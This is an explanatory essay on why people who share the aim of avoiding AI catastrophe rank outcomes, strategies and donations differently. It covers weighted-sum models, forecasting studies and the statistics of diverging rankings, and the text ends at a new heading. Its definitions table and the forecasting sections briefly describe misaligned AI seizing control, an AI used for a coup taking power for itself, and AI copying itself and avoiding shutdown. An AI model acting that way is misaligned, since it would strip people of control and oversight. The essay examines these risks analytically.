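# Why people who share the goal of avoiding AI catastrophe set different priorities

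## What do people concerned about AI catastrophe agree on, and where do they split?

Advanced artificial intelligence could cause disasters of many sizes, up to human extinction. The field of AI safety formed to prevent them, and its members roughly agree on what the danger is. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, both of the field's older camps believe that powerful AI will matter enormously, will probably arrive within a decade, and may well end badly. People in the field agree less about what to do.

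Two donors illustrate the split. Michael Dickens (2025), in *Where I Am Donating in 2025*, put the chance of doom at around 50% and said he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, a nonprofit that organises protests and letter-writing campaigns. He wants a global ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms humans at almost every intellectual task, until someone proves it safe. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplies most of the money of Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy), the biggest funder in AI safety. According to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, its grants in 2025 included $36.6 million for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, nearly $40 million for MATS, a research fellowship, and $25.6 million for BlueDot Impact, which prepares newcomers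 for work in the field. Coefficient Giving took up AI after its leaders, sceptical at first, came to think an extinction-level catastrophe was possible this century. Dickens has the same fear but would spend the money on stopping the technology.

### The outcomes people want to prevent

People in this debate use several overlapping terms for what they fear, and some of their quarrels come from two readings of one word.

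| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | An event that does serious harm to human well-being worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers | The influenza pandemic of 1918 |
| Human extinction | The death of every human, with no descendants left | An engineered pathogen that leaves no survivors |
| Existential catastrophe | An event that permanently destroys most of the value the future could have had | A nuclear war after which civilisation never recovers |
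| AI takeover | AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humanity | The systems that run armies and power grids stop obeying orders, and nobody can switch them off |
| AI-enabled human takeover | A person or small group uses AI to seize lasting, illegitimate power | A president replaces soldiers and police with machines that obey him alone, then cancels elections for good |
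| Suffering risk (s-risk) | The risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any that has existed on Earth | An automated economy runs on vast numbers of digital minds that suffer |
| Lock-in | An event after which some feature of the world, such as who rules, persists for a very long time | A ruler who does not age keeps power for thousands of years |

The distinction between a global and an existential catastrophe goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2012) sorts risks by scope, from one person to nearly all future generations, and by severity, from barely noticeable to "crushing". An existential risk is at the far end of both scales. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza were global catastrophes but not existential ones. They killed tens of millions of people, yet humanity recovered, and they scarcely show on a graph of world population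 over the twentieth century.

Extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, though authors dispute whether the word means the end of the human line or of all intelligent life that began on Earth. Bostrom lists three other kinds, none of which requires anyone to die. Humanity might survive but never reach the technology it could have had, it might reach that technology but use it in a dismal and irreversible way, or it might start well and then permanently ruin its prospects. A stable world government that blocked all further technical progress would be an example of the first of these, even if its subjects lived about as comfortably as people do today. Such a regime might be an existential catastrophe without being a global one in the table's sense, because almost all of the loss would be in what never came to exist. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Existential risk* gives permanent global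 totalitarianism as an example alongside extinction.

AI takeover and human extinction overlap, but either could happen without the other. A pathogen could kill everyone with no AI involved, and an AI system could rule over living humans. The two also differ in what follows. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that an AI system that had killed or disempowered humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. Calling that an existential catastrophe therefore means judging that the AI civilisation would be much worse than the human one it replaced, as most people who fear takeover believe. Someone who calls an empty planet an existential catastrophe is instead judging that some civilisation is better than none.

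The harm from a human takeover depends heavily on how long it lasts and how far it reaches. Past tyrannies ended partly because tyrants died and their successors wanted other things. Forethought imagines Stalin in the 1950s with the means to upload his mind, or to train an AI that closely imitated him, and then to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. Without outside interference, that regime could last indefinitely. It might not even need surveillance or repression, because a ruler who can design the next generation of citizens, most of them AI systems, can design them to approve of him and never rebel.

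This is lock-in, which turns a coup into an existential catastrophe. Forethought uses a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, in which there is real uncertainty before the moment of lock-in about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run, and only a much smaller set of possibilities remains likely afterwards. The term is neutral, since a good constitution that AI systems enforced for a million years would count as lock-in just as much as a bad one.

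One kind of takeover can also lead to the other. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone who uses AI to seize power must trust the AI and cannot easily have humans oversee it, so a misaligned system (one whose goals differ from those its makers intended) could seize power for itself.

Suffering risks (s-risks) are the hardest to place, because authors disagree over whether they count as existential. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, separates them by cause into by-products of some large project, deliberate harm by powerful agents, and natural processes that no agent directs. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) treats s-risks and existential risks as distinct and gives a numerical case. Suppose the future already holds 10^35 happy individuals and some event adds 10^25 unhappy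 ones. The event is an s-risk because the unhappy beings would outnumber everyone who has ever lived many times over. But they would make up only one in ten billion of the population, so most of the future's value would survive and the event would not be existential, at least for someone who lets happiness offset suffering. A talk from the same organisation, *S-risks* (2017), called s-risks the worst existential risks. Under the definitions in the table, the categories overlap. A future that consisted mostly of misery would belong to both, the 10^25 case is only an s-risk, and a lifeless Earth is existential but contains no suffering.

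### From a shared goal to a particular project

Someone who wants to avoid an AI catastrophe has to make several decisions before funding a particular organisation. They start with an abstract goal, such as bringing humanity safely through the arrival of advanced AI. They then choose an outcome to prevent, a strategy for preventing it, and a project that carries out the strategy. Each choice requires judgements that do not follow from the step before. To choose an outcome, they need some idea of how likely each disaster is and of its moral weight, meaning how bad it is compared with the others. To choose a strategy, they have to guess what governments, companies and machines will do. To choose a project, they have to consider practical questions, such as whether an organisation is competent and who else already pays for its work.

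Dickens explains his own priorities at nearly every level, from the outcome he fears to the projects he favors. He most wants to prevent extinction by misaligned AI. His strategy is a worldwide halt, with national regulation as a step towards it. He does not expect this plan to succeed and calls it merely less bad than the alternatives, mainly because he thinks other people overrate them. He chose PauseAI US partly for its letters to members of Congress, since he knew of nobody else running such campaigns. A reader could fully accept his view of the danger and still disagree with him at any of these points.

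Many do disagree with him about strategy. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, warned investors in its 2026 prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company argues that a careful developer at the front of the field can make rivals compete on safety. According to Justen, its defenders add that only such a company can do or apply the necessary research on the most advanced systems and raise a credible alarm if the whole field runs into danger. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 over safety. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported that he joined more than 100 protesters outside the company's San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build still more powerful AI without human direction. The company and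 the protesters warn of the same outcome, as did the scientists and heads of AI companies who signed a 2023 statement on extinction risk that included no strategy.

People who share a broad priority can still disagree about which organisations to fund. *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* and Dickens both favour advocacy over research for the next donation. The post recommends 501(c)(4)s, American nonprofits that may lobby without limit but whose donors get no tax deduction. Dickens replied in the comments that ordinary charities doing advocacy were also short of money, and that the tax category mattered less than the kind of work.

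People who rank the dangers differently sometimes still support the same action. Dickens also worries about the misuse of AI, suffering that might result from conflict, and how future AI systems will treat animals, and he tentatively thinks a pause would be the best way to handle all of these. Someone who ranked those dangers above extinction could join the same protest.

### What matters most and what needs the next dollar

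Much of the debate about priorities is about marginal priorities, meaning where one more unit of money or labour would do the most good, given what everyone else already does. This depends on the size of a problem, its tractability (how much progress extra effort would bring) and its neglectedness (how little effort it receives at present). In an earlier report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Dickens covered 34 areas and 77 organisations, asked where the next dollar or full-time worker would most reduce risk, and identified policy advocacy and communication as neglected.

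A simple model makes the idea precise. Let p be the probability of a bad outcome, w its moral weight, t the tractability of work against it, and F the funding that this work already receives. If each doubling of funding buys the same amount of progress, then the value of one extra dollar is proportional to

p × w × t / F

A problem with the largest p × w on the list can still offer a poor return if F is large, because the easy gains have already been made.

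Dickens applies this kind of reasoning to animals. Suppose an AI aligned with human wishes has an 80% chance of being good for animals and a 20% chance of being bad for them. Dickens puts the chance of doom at about 50%, so aligned AI would arrive in the other half of cases and go badly for animals in a fifth of those, or about 10% of all cases. Misalignment is therefore about five times as likely as aligned AI that is bad for animals. If the two disasters are equally bad and equally tractable, an extra dollar does more good spent on animals than on AI safety whenever the animal cause has less than a fifth of AI safety's funding. Dickens believes it has far less. At one hundredth of the funding (a figure chosen only for illustration), the dollar would do twenty times as much good.

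He still gave nothing to that cause, because he thought his favourite projects to prevent extinction were perhaps even more neglected than work on animals, although AI safety as a whole was not. How neglected an area looks depends on how finely one divides the field, and F is hard to measure even when the division is clear. For example, *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead* counted only three policy grants among the 158 that Coefficient Giving listed for 2025, but a reader quickly named five more, each above $1 million.

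So "this work deserves more money now" and "this problem matters most" are separate claims, and one can be true without the other. The same post praises Redwood, MATS and BlueDot while urging donors to give elsewhere. Its case is based on the gap in federal lobbying spending in 2025, when eleven large technology companies spent over $105 million and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety spent $310,000.

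How other people would respond also matters. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, another forum post, starts from the fact that AI companies have commercial reasons to fund some safety research, because accidents bring lawsuits and regulation. They will fund it until another dollar would earn more elsewhere. If a charity then pays for similar research, the companies can spend less of their own money, and the total hardly changes. The charity avoids this problem if it funds work that the companies would never have funded.

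Marginal priorities also change as funding grows. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that Anthropic's seven founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but that the causes are undecided. One per cent of that would be about twice the $530 million that, by Justen's count, Coefficient Giving has directed to AI risk since 2016.

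### The main groups

Technical alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and to detect and contain systems that do not. Governance specialists, at institutes such as GovAI, work on laws, standards and international agreements that would bind the companies and states building AI. Advocates of a pause want to halt or slow development of the most advanced AI. They include PauseAI's protesters and the AI Futures Project, a research nonprofit whose plan would delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suffering-focused researchers, many of them around the Center on Long-Term Risk, prioritize preventing extreme suffering over creating happiness, and look for the worst ways the future could go. A person may belong to more than one of these groups.

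AI ethics researchers study injustice and other concrete harms from AI systems, such as racial bias in facial recognition, and many of them doubt that distant catastrophes should be the top priority. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers treat alignment as a problem of control, while ethics researchers treat it as a problem of justice. Ethics researchers belong in an account of priorities because the two communities compete for the same public attention and funding, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026).

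## Do they disagree about values or about facts?

Two donors may both choose to fund work against AI-enabled coups over alignment research, one because of a value and the other because of a belief about facts. The first may think that permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as extinction. The second may think extinction is far worse than dictatorship but doubt that alignment research does much to prevent it.

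### Priorities as a weighted sum

Suppose a donor compares several projects, each of which makes several bad outcomes less likely. The priority of a project is the sum, over the outcomes, of each outcome's moral weight times the fall in its probability that one more unit of money would buy:

priority = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + w₃ × d₃

Here w is again moral weight, and d is the fall in probability, which corresponds to p × t / F in the formula for a single outcome.

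The numbers in the following example are invented. Their unit could be one chance in a million for each extra million dollars. "Lock-in" means lasting rule by an illegitimate regime, and a "recoverable catastrophe" is a global catastrophe that humanity eventually recovers from.

| Project | Fall in probability of extinction | Fall in probability of lock-in | Fall in probability of recoverable catastrophe |
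|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Work against human takeover | 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Disaster preparedness | 0.5 | 0 | 20 |

A donor gives extinction a weight of 100, lock-in 30 and recoverable catastrophe 1. Alignment research then scores 3 × 100 + 1 × 30 + 1 × 1 = 331, well ahead of the other two projects. The order can change if the donor changes either the weights or the estimates.

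| Assumptions | Alignment research | Work against human takeover | Disaster preparedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of 100, 30 and 1 | **331** | 201 | 70 |
| Lock-in weight raised to 90 | 391 | **501** | 70 |
| First weights, but alignment research cuts extinction risk by 1 instead of 3 | 131 | **201** | 70 |
| Weights of 100, 10 and 20 | 330 | 120 | **450** |

In the second row, the donor has changed a value by giving more weight to lock-in. Work against takeover ties with alignment research at 363.5 points when that weight is 62.5, and ranks first above it. In the third row, the weights are the original ones, but the donor now thinks alignment research does less to prevent extinction. The same two projects change places when its estimated effect on extinction drops below 1.7. In the last row, the donor cares much more about disasters that humanity survives, and puts preparedness first.

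So neither a stated priority nor a full list of scores is enough to tell whether values or beliefs caused the priority. The donor with a lock-in weight of 90 has scores of 391, 501 and 70. A donor who keeps the weight at 30 but thinks that alignment research and work against takeover each do three times as much to prevent lock-in (3 and 15 instead of 1 and 5) has the same scores, because only the product of weight and probability enters the sum.

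Someone could tell these two donors apart only by asking them about outcomes with the probabilities held fixed, such as whether they would rather cut the chance of extinction by one percentage point or the chance of lock-in by two points. The donor who gives lock-in a weight of 90 would choose to reduce lock-in (180 against 100), and the donor who gives it a weight of 30 would choose to reduce extinction (100 against 60).

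Agreement can also hide a difference in values. Under the original estimates, a donor who weighs lock-in at 5 and one who weighs it at 60 would both fund alignment research. They could work together for years without learning that one considers permanent tyranny twelve times as bad as the other does.

### Other reasons to choose differently

People with the same moral weights and forecasts may still make different choices, because they treat small probabilities differently. If outcomes are weighted by their probability, a one-in-a-million chance of losing a billion lives is as bad as the certain loss of a thousand. Some people refuse to act on chances that small, or on probabilities estimated from argument alone, without past cases.

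The problem is worse when nobody knows the odds. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, illustrates this with a die in *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*. One side certainly has a star, and three others might. Someone asking how confident to be of rolling a star could reasonably answer 1/6, while someone asking whether a star could come up might answer 4/6. CSET argues that uncertainty about AI risk comes more from ignorance than from chance. Two people could therefore agree on all the evidence and still use figures that differ by a factor of four, more than enough to reorder the projects in the example.

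Priorities also depend on how far ahead people look. Most of the harm from lock-in would fall on people not yet born, so a donor who looks only a few decades ahead will give lock-in little weight. The same donor will also see less difference between extinction and a disaster that kills half of humanity. How much worse extinction would be is partly a question of population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about the value of lives that might never begin.

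Because of comparative advantage, the best field for a person's career can differ from the best field for their donations. A virologist might do five times as much good in disaster preparedness as the average worker there. On the original numbers, she would score 350 in that field and 331 in alignment research, so she should stay in virology but donate her spare money to alignment research.

Finally, other people's funding can change the order, as the F in the earlier formula implies. If a large foundation doubles the budget for alignment research, the score for alignment research halves from 331 to about 166, below the 201 for work against takeover. A donor who knows about the grant and one who doesn't would then disagree about where to give, even if they agreed about everything else.

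### An experiment with sceptics and worriers

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about AI risk. In its forecasting tournament the year before, the median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate predictions) gave it a 0.38% chance, and neither group persuaded the other.

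*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the follow-up, an adversarial collaboration, which is a study in which opponents work together to find evidence that would change their minds. The researchers recruited eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven people worried about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, suggested many of the worried participants.

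For eight weeks the two sides read each other's arguments, debated online and met in pairs for video calls, usually with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined that as extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left either fewer than a million people alive or a world economy smaller than $1 trillion a year.

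The median sceptic's forecast of existential catastrophe went from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried group lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to new government and public attention to AI after the release of GPT-4. A fourth had shifted some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. Under the study's definition, AI systems could rule over billions of living people without causing an existential catastrophe, so a participant could lower that forecast without becoming less afraid of AI.

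When the researchers asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, each group described the other's position much as the other group did, so ignorance of the other side's case does not seem to explain the gap. Sceptics said that many separate things would have to go wrong, that killing every human is hard, and that nobody had yet observed the behaviour the theory predicts. Worried participants said that progress was fast, that nobody knew how to align advanced systems, and that companies had reasons to cut corners.

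Adversarial collaborations in other fields also tend to have mixed effects on participants' beliefs. According to *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify.

### The questions that might have closed the gap

The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would shift people's long-term forecasts. They and the participants came up with about 250 ideas and collected forecasts on the few dozen most promising. If the two sides disagreed about 2100 mainly because they expected different things in the next few years, some of these questions should have explained much of the gap.

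None did. The best question was whether METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The median worried participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%.

The researchers calculated the effect on one typical pair, under the aliases Yael and Blake. Yael put the chance of catastrophe at 22.9% and Blake at 0.2%. Yael would raise her estimate to 30.5% if testers found the abilities and lower it to 19.4% if they did not. Blake's estimate would barely change either way. The gap between them would therefore widen to about 30 percentage points or narrow to about 19. Both thought the testers were more likely not to find the abilities, so they could expect the answer to reduce their disagreement by only about 5%, or roughly one percentage point.

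Part of the reason is that someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% cannot, without contradicting that estimate, expect more than a one-in-ten chance of learning something that raises it above 1%. So the answer to any single question about the near future is unlikely to bring them close to 20%.

The two groups also drew different conclusions from the same imagined news. If most people who had thought carefully about alignment came to agree on a solution in principle, the median worried participant would cut their forecast of the risk to 2%, while the median sceptic would not change theirs. Participants on both sides disagreed about what very fast economic growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought that growth above 15% in some year before 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought it would make it less likely, since it might mean people had learned to control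 powerful AI.

Rosenberg and colleagues found that many of these differences stemmed from a disagreement about evidence. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. Worried participants started from the fate of other species, such as the large mammals that disappeared from most continents after humans arrived. Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but sceptics thought the extraordinary claim was that AI would kill everybody, while worried participants thought it was that humanity would survive alongside something smarter.

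This is a disagreement about facts, but more evidence may not resolve it for a long time. The economist Robert Aumann proved that rational people with identical prior beliefs cannot keep disagreeing once their conclusions and their rationality are common knowledge among them. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical priors is problematic in practice. The participants in the collaboration clearly did not start with the same priors.

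### When the time frame is a thousand years

The groups came much closer when the researchers asked about the next thousand years and about a wider range of harms, including extinction, the loss of half the population, and a drop in average human well-being to below 4 on a scale of 10.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
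| Severe harm from AI before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2100 and 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| Severe harm from AI between 2200 and 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Severe harm from AI at any time in the thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

(The periods do not add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

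On these figures, the sceptics thought severe harm was almost as likely as the worried group did, but expected it centuries later. Leaders within AI safety also disagree about when powerful AI will arrive. People who expect it late have less reason to act now, even if they care about the distant future, because work done today may be useless against machines built four hundred years from now.

Some sceptics found even their own low estimates alarming. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of AI killing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%. These sceptics disagreed with the worried group about probabilities but might have supported the same policies.

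The weighted sum explains this. Suppose a sceptic thinks that both AI projects in the invented example achieve only a fifth as much as the original donor believes. Alignment research falls to about 66 and work against takeover to about 40, so their order stays the same, but disaster preparedness, at 70, now ranks above both. A person's overall estimate of AI risk may therefore determine whether they work on AI at all without affecting which AI project they would choose.

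The forecasts were shaky. Participants first spent about ten minutes on whether AI would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. The worried group's median forecast was that such incidents would raise the chance of existential catastrophe to 37%. After the group spent about an hour on a version of the same question, its median was 17%, lower than its starting forecast. As Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology well over many decades.

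### How the forecasts have held up

By mid-2025, 38 of the questions from the original tournament had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities each group had assigned to the scores that language models reached on three tests. The experts gave 21.4% and the superforecasters 9.3% for MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; 25% and 7.2% for MMLU, a test of general knowledge; and 43.5% and 20.1% for QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts.

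Most of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration were superforecasters from that tournament, so these results count somewhat against their view that AI would advance slowly. The results are much weaker evidence about whether advanced AI will be dangerous, because a sceptic could admit to having misjudged the speed of progress and still doubt that machines will want to kill anyone.

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In 2026 it asked them for new estimates of when human-level AI will arrive (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*) and for the chance that AI will directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*). This lower threshold includes many disasters that the 2023 definition of existential catastrophe excluded.

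### Common ground between two views of the future

Two widely read works of April 2025 gave opposing views of AI's future. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research, accelerating progress towards superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI would change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

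That July, people from both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years. To their surprise, they found none. Nicholas Carlini, who also attended, drafted a joint statement with authors from both sides. Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) published it as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement.

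Much of the agreement about the future is conditional. "Strong AGI" here means systems that can learn, adapt, work alone and cooperate at least as well as the best humans, and can do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Both sides accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI within the next decade would be far from normal. They disagree about whether it will arrive that soon. On the *AI 2027* side, three forecasters gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least another 50 years. They think strong AGI cannot be developed in a laboratory alone, because a system would need long experience in the real world, which limits how quickly it can be developed.

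The other points of agreement are about policy. Both sides say alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control nuclear weapons or make governments' decisions. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Both also say that rapidly improving AI in secret would be dangerous, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI systems can improve themselves all the way to superintelligence.

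So people with very different forecasts can support many of the same measures. But the statement does not rank the measures, and people who agree that all six are worth doing may still disagree about which should get the next dollar. Alignment research is a likely example. Kapoor and Narayanan support it but expect other methods of control to help contain the risks. *AI 2027* predicts that those other methods will fail as systems become more superhuman, so it considers alignment extremely important. In the weighted sum, both would give alignment research a positive number, but the number from *AI 2027* would be much larger.

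They still disagree partly about how to decide, as well as about what to expect. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the *AI 2027* side rejects the idea that policymakers can label some risks "speculative" and give them low priority, or that they need not prepare for risks that are not immediate enough. These are again differences over small probabilities and time horizons, and a better forecast would not remove them. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that a middle ground between the two positions is hard to find and that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

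Neither the joint statement nor the adversarial collaboration can show how much moral weights matter. The collaboration asked participants how likely various disasters were, and the statement set out predictions and policies. Neither recorded how much risk of recoverable disaster people would accept to avoid a given risk of extinction, or whether they thought permanent tyranny would be worse than an empty planet. Some participants in the collaboration remarked that they would not necessarily mind if AI replaced humans as the main force in the world. Others presumably would mind, but the forecasts do not show this difference.

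### How often arguments about AI risk turn on values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), a newer study, looked for value disagreements directly. It used a group of language models to break down arguments about the risks of AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. The models split each argument into premises and labelled them as claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. They also filled in premises that a speaker had relied on but never stated, which mattered because speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unstated.

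The models then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and looked for where the two conflicted. They set aside any conflict that would disappear if the speakers settled a more basic one. In the average pair, 40% of the remaining conflicts were about causes, 26% about forecasts, 19% about current facts and 11% about values. Values made up about 17% of the premises in those arguments, so speakers disagreed about them less often than one would expect from how often they came up.

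The method can detect conflicts over values. In the debate over AI companions, a third of the conflicts were about values, although the sample was small. Eugenia Kuyda, the founder of a companion app, argued that conversations with AI reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute her measurements, but he doubted that an artificial friend could provide what makes friendship valuable.

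The podcast arguments and the adversarial collaboration both suggest that people who disagree about the existential risk from AI mostly disagree about what will happen and why. They don't show what divides people who already agree that AI is dangerous. Two people who think extinction would be terrible can argue about whether AI will kill everyone without mentioning moral weights. The weights start to matter when someone has to choose between preventing extinction and preventing something else. Koçak and colleagues compared the computer scientists Yann LeCun, who thinks gradual development will keep AI manageable, and Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks permanent control of superintelligence is impossible. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but the comparison doesn't indicate how much either would give up to prevent a lasting dictatorship instead.

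## Why do similar values pick different best options?

Two donors with nearly the same moral weights and forecasts will agree about most projects but may disagree about which is best. Much of the reason is that two long rankings can be very similar and still have different items at the top, and a donor with one grant to make cares mostly about the top.

### Tall men and basketball players

In *Why the tails come apart*, Lewis (2015; first version posted on LessWrong in 2014) argues from examples in sport and money that two measures can rise together across a population while different people come top on each. Height helps in basketball, and the average player in the NBA, the top American league, is about 6 feet 7 inches tall, yet thousands of American men are taller than that and do not play in the NBA. The fastest tennis serves on record came from good players, but not from the best of their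 time. The highest earners tend to be clever but are seldom the cleverest people. Lewis calls this pattern the tails coming apart, a tail being the far end of a distribution.

One possible explanation is that too much of a helpful trait can be harmful. A very tall player may lose agility, for example. Lewis suspects that such trade-offs are common but doubts that every pair of measures has one, and his own explanation does not depend on them.

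Lewis imagines that wealth depends only on intelligence and conscientiousness, which matter equally and are unrelated to each other. If ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, then by his rough count about 500 are three above. (A standard deviation is a measure of spread. In a normal distribution, or bell curve, about two thirds of people are within one standard deviation of the average.) The most conscientious of the ten is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average in conscientiousness, and the most conscientious of the 500 about 3. The highest total is therefore around 5.5 (4 + 1.5) in the small group and around 6 (3 + 3) in the large one. The group of ten is richer on average, but the richest person probably comes from the group of 500.

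The two measures can also be a donor's estimate of how good each charity is and how good it actually is. Even if the estimates are good, the top-rated charity is probably not the best one. So two donors with identical values would often choose different favourites just because they made different errors.

### Moral views at the extremes

Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, applied the idea to concepts. Scandinavians rank highest when researchers ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin Americans when they ask how much positive emotion people feel, and Africans when they ask how meaningful people's lives are. Everyone learns the word "happy" from easy cases, such as a rich man with a loving family and a prisoner in constant pain, but those cases do not determine whether Finland is happier than Costa Rica. Alexander suggests that two people could agree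 on 99.9% of questions about happiness and never notice that their concepts of it differ slightly.

Alexander thinks morality works the same way. Most moral systems condemn stealing from the poor and approve of giving to charity, partly because people judge a system by whether it gets such cases right. He compares the systems to San Francisco Bay Area train lines that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then split, with the Red Line going to Richmond and the Green Line to Warm Springs, at the other end of the map. Beyond the cases where the systems agree, a utilitarian (someone who wants as much total well-being as possible) might want to fill the universe with drugged, blissful rats, while a religious believer might want everyone to sing hymns forever.

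Much of the debate about AI concerns outcomes far outside ordinary experience, where moral views that agree on everyday cases can diverge. People who agree about theft and charity have never had to find out whether they also agree about an empty planet, a dictatorship that lasts a million years, or a civilisation of machines.

Alexander was not sure that the statistical comparison was strong enough. People with the strongest arms still have a good grip, but a believer would find a universe of blissful nervous tissue abominable, not second best. If Alexander is right, agreement between moral views can turn into opposition at the extremes, and the calculations below understate the problem because they assume the same correlation everywhere.

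### The mathematics of two rankings

Suppose that two sides, A and B, each score every project on a long list. Each side measures its scores from its own average, in standard deviations. The scores are jointly normal, which means that each side's scores follow a bell curve and so does any weighted sum of the two. Let r be the correlation between them, from 0 for unrelated scores to 1 for identical ones. Then

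B's score = r × A's score + √(1 − r²) × noise

where the noise is a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 that has nothing to do with A's score. The noise averages zero, so a project that scores x for A scores r × x on average for B. At r = 0.5, a project four standard deviations above average for A is only two above average for B. (Lewis gives this example too, but he calls 0.5 the "R-square", which is the square of r.)

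Differences in either values or beliefs can lower r. The weighted sum from the previous section gives an idea of how far values alone might lower it. Suppose that the donors agree about the facts, and that projects vary independently, and by the same amount, in how much they reduce each of the three bad outcomes. The correlation between two donors' scores is then the cosine of the angle between their lists of moral weights, a and b:

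r = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) / (√(a₁² + a₂² + a₃²) × √(b₁² + b₂² + b₃²))

One donor in the earlier example gave extinction, lock-in and recoverable catastrophe weights of 100, 30 and 1. Another gave them 100, 90 and 1. Their weights for lock-in differ by a factor of three, but r is still 0.90. If the second donor had instead used the first donor's weights with extinction and lock-in swapped, giving 30, 100 and 1, r would be 0.55.

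With only two projects on the list, the chance that both sides prefer the same one is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, or about 86% at r = 0.9. The chance falls as the list grows, and the statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved in 1960 that it tends to zero for any r below 1. In *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, Gwern used simulations to find how strong the correlation must be for a 50% chance that both sides share a favourite.

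| Projects on the list | Correlation needed for a 50% chance of the same favourite |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.85 |
| 70 | 0.90 |
| 193 | 0.92 |

The two donors who disagreed about lock-in would therefore be more likely than not to choose different favourites from a list of 100 projects.

### How much each side loses

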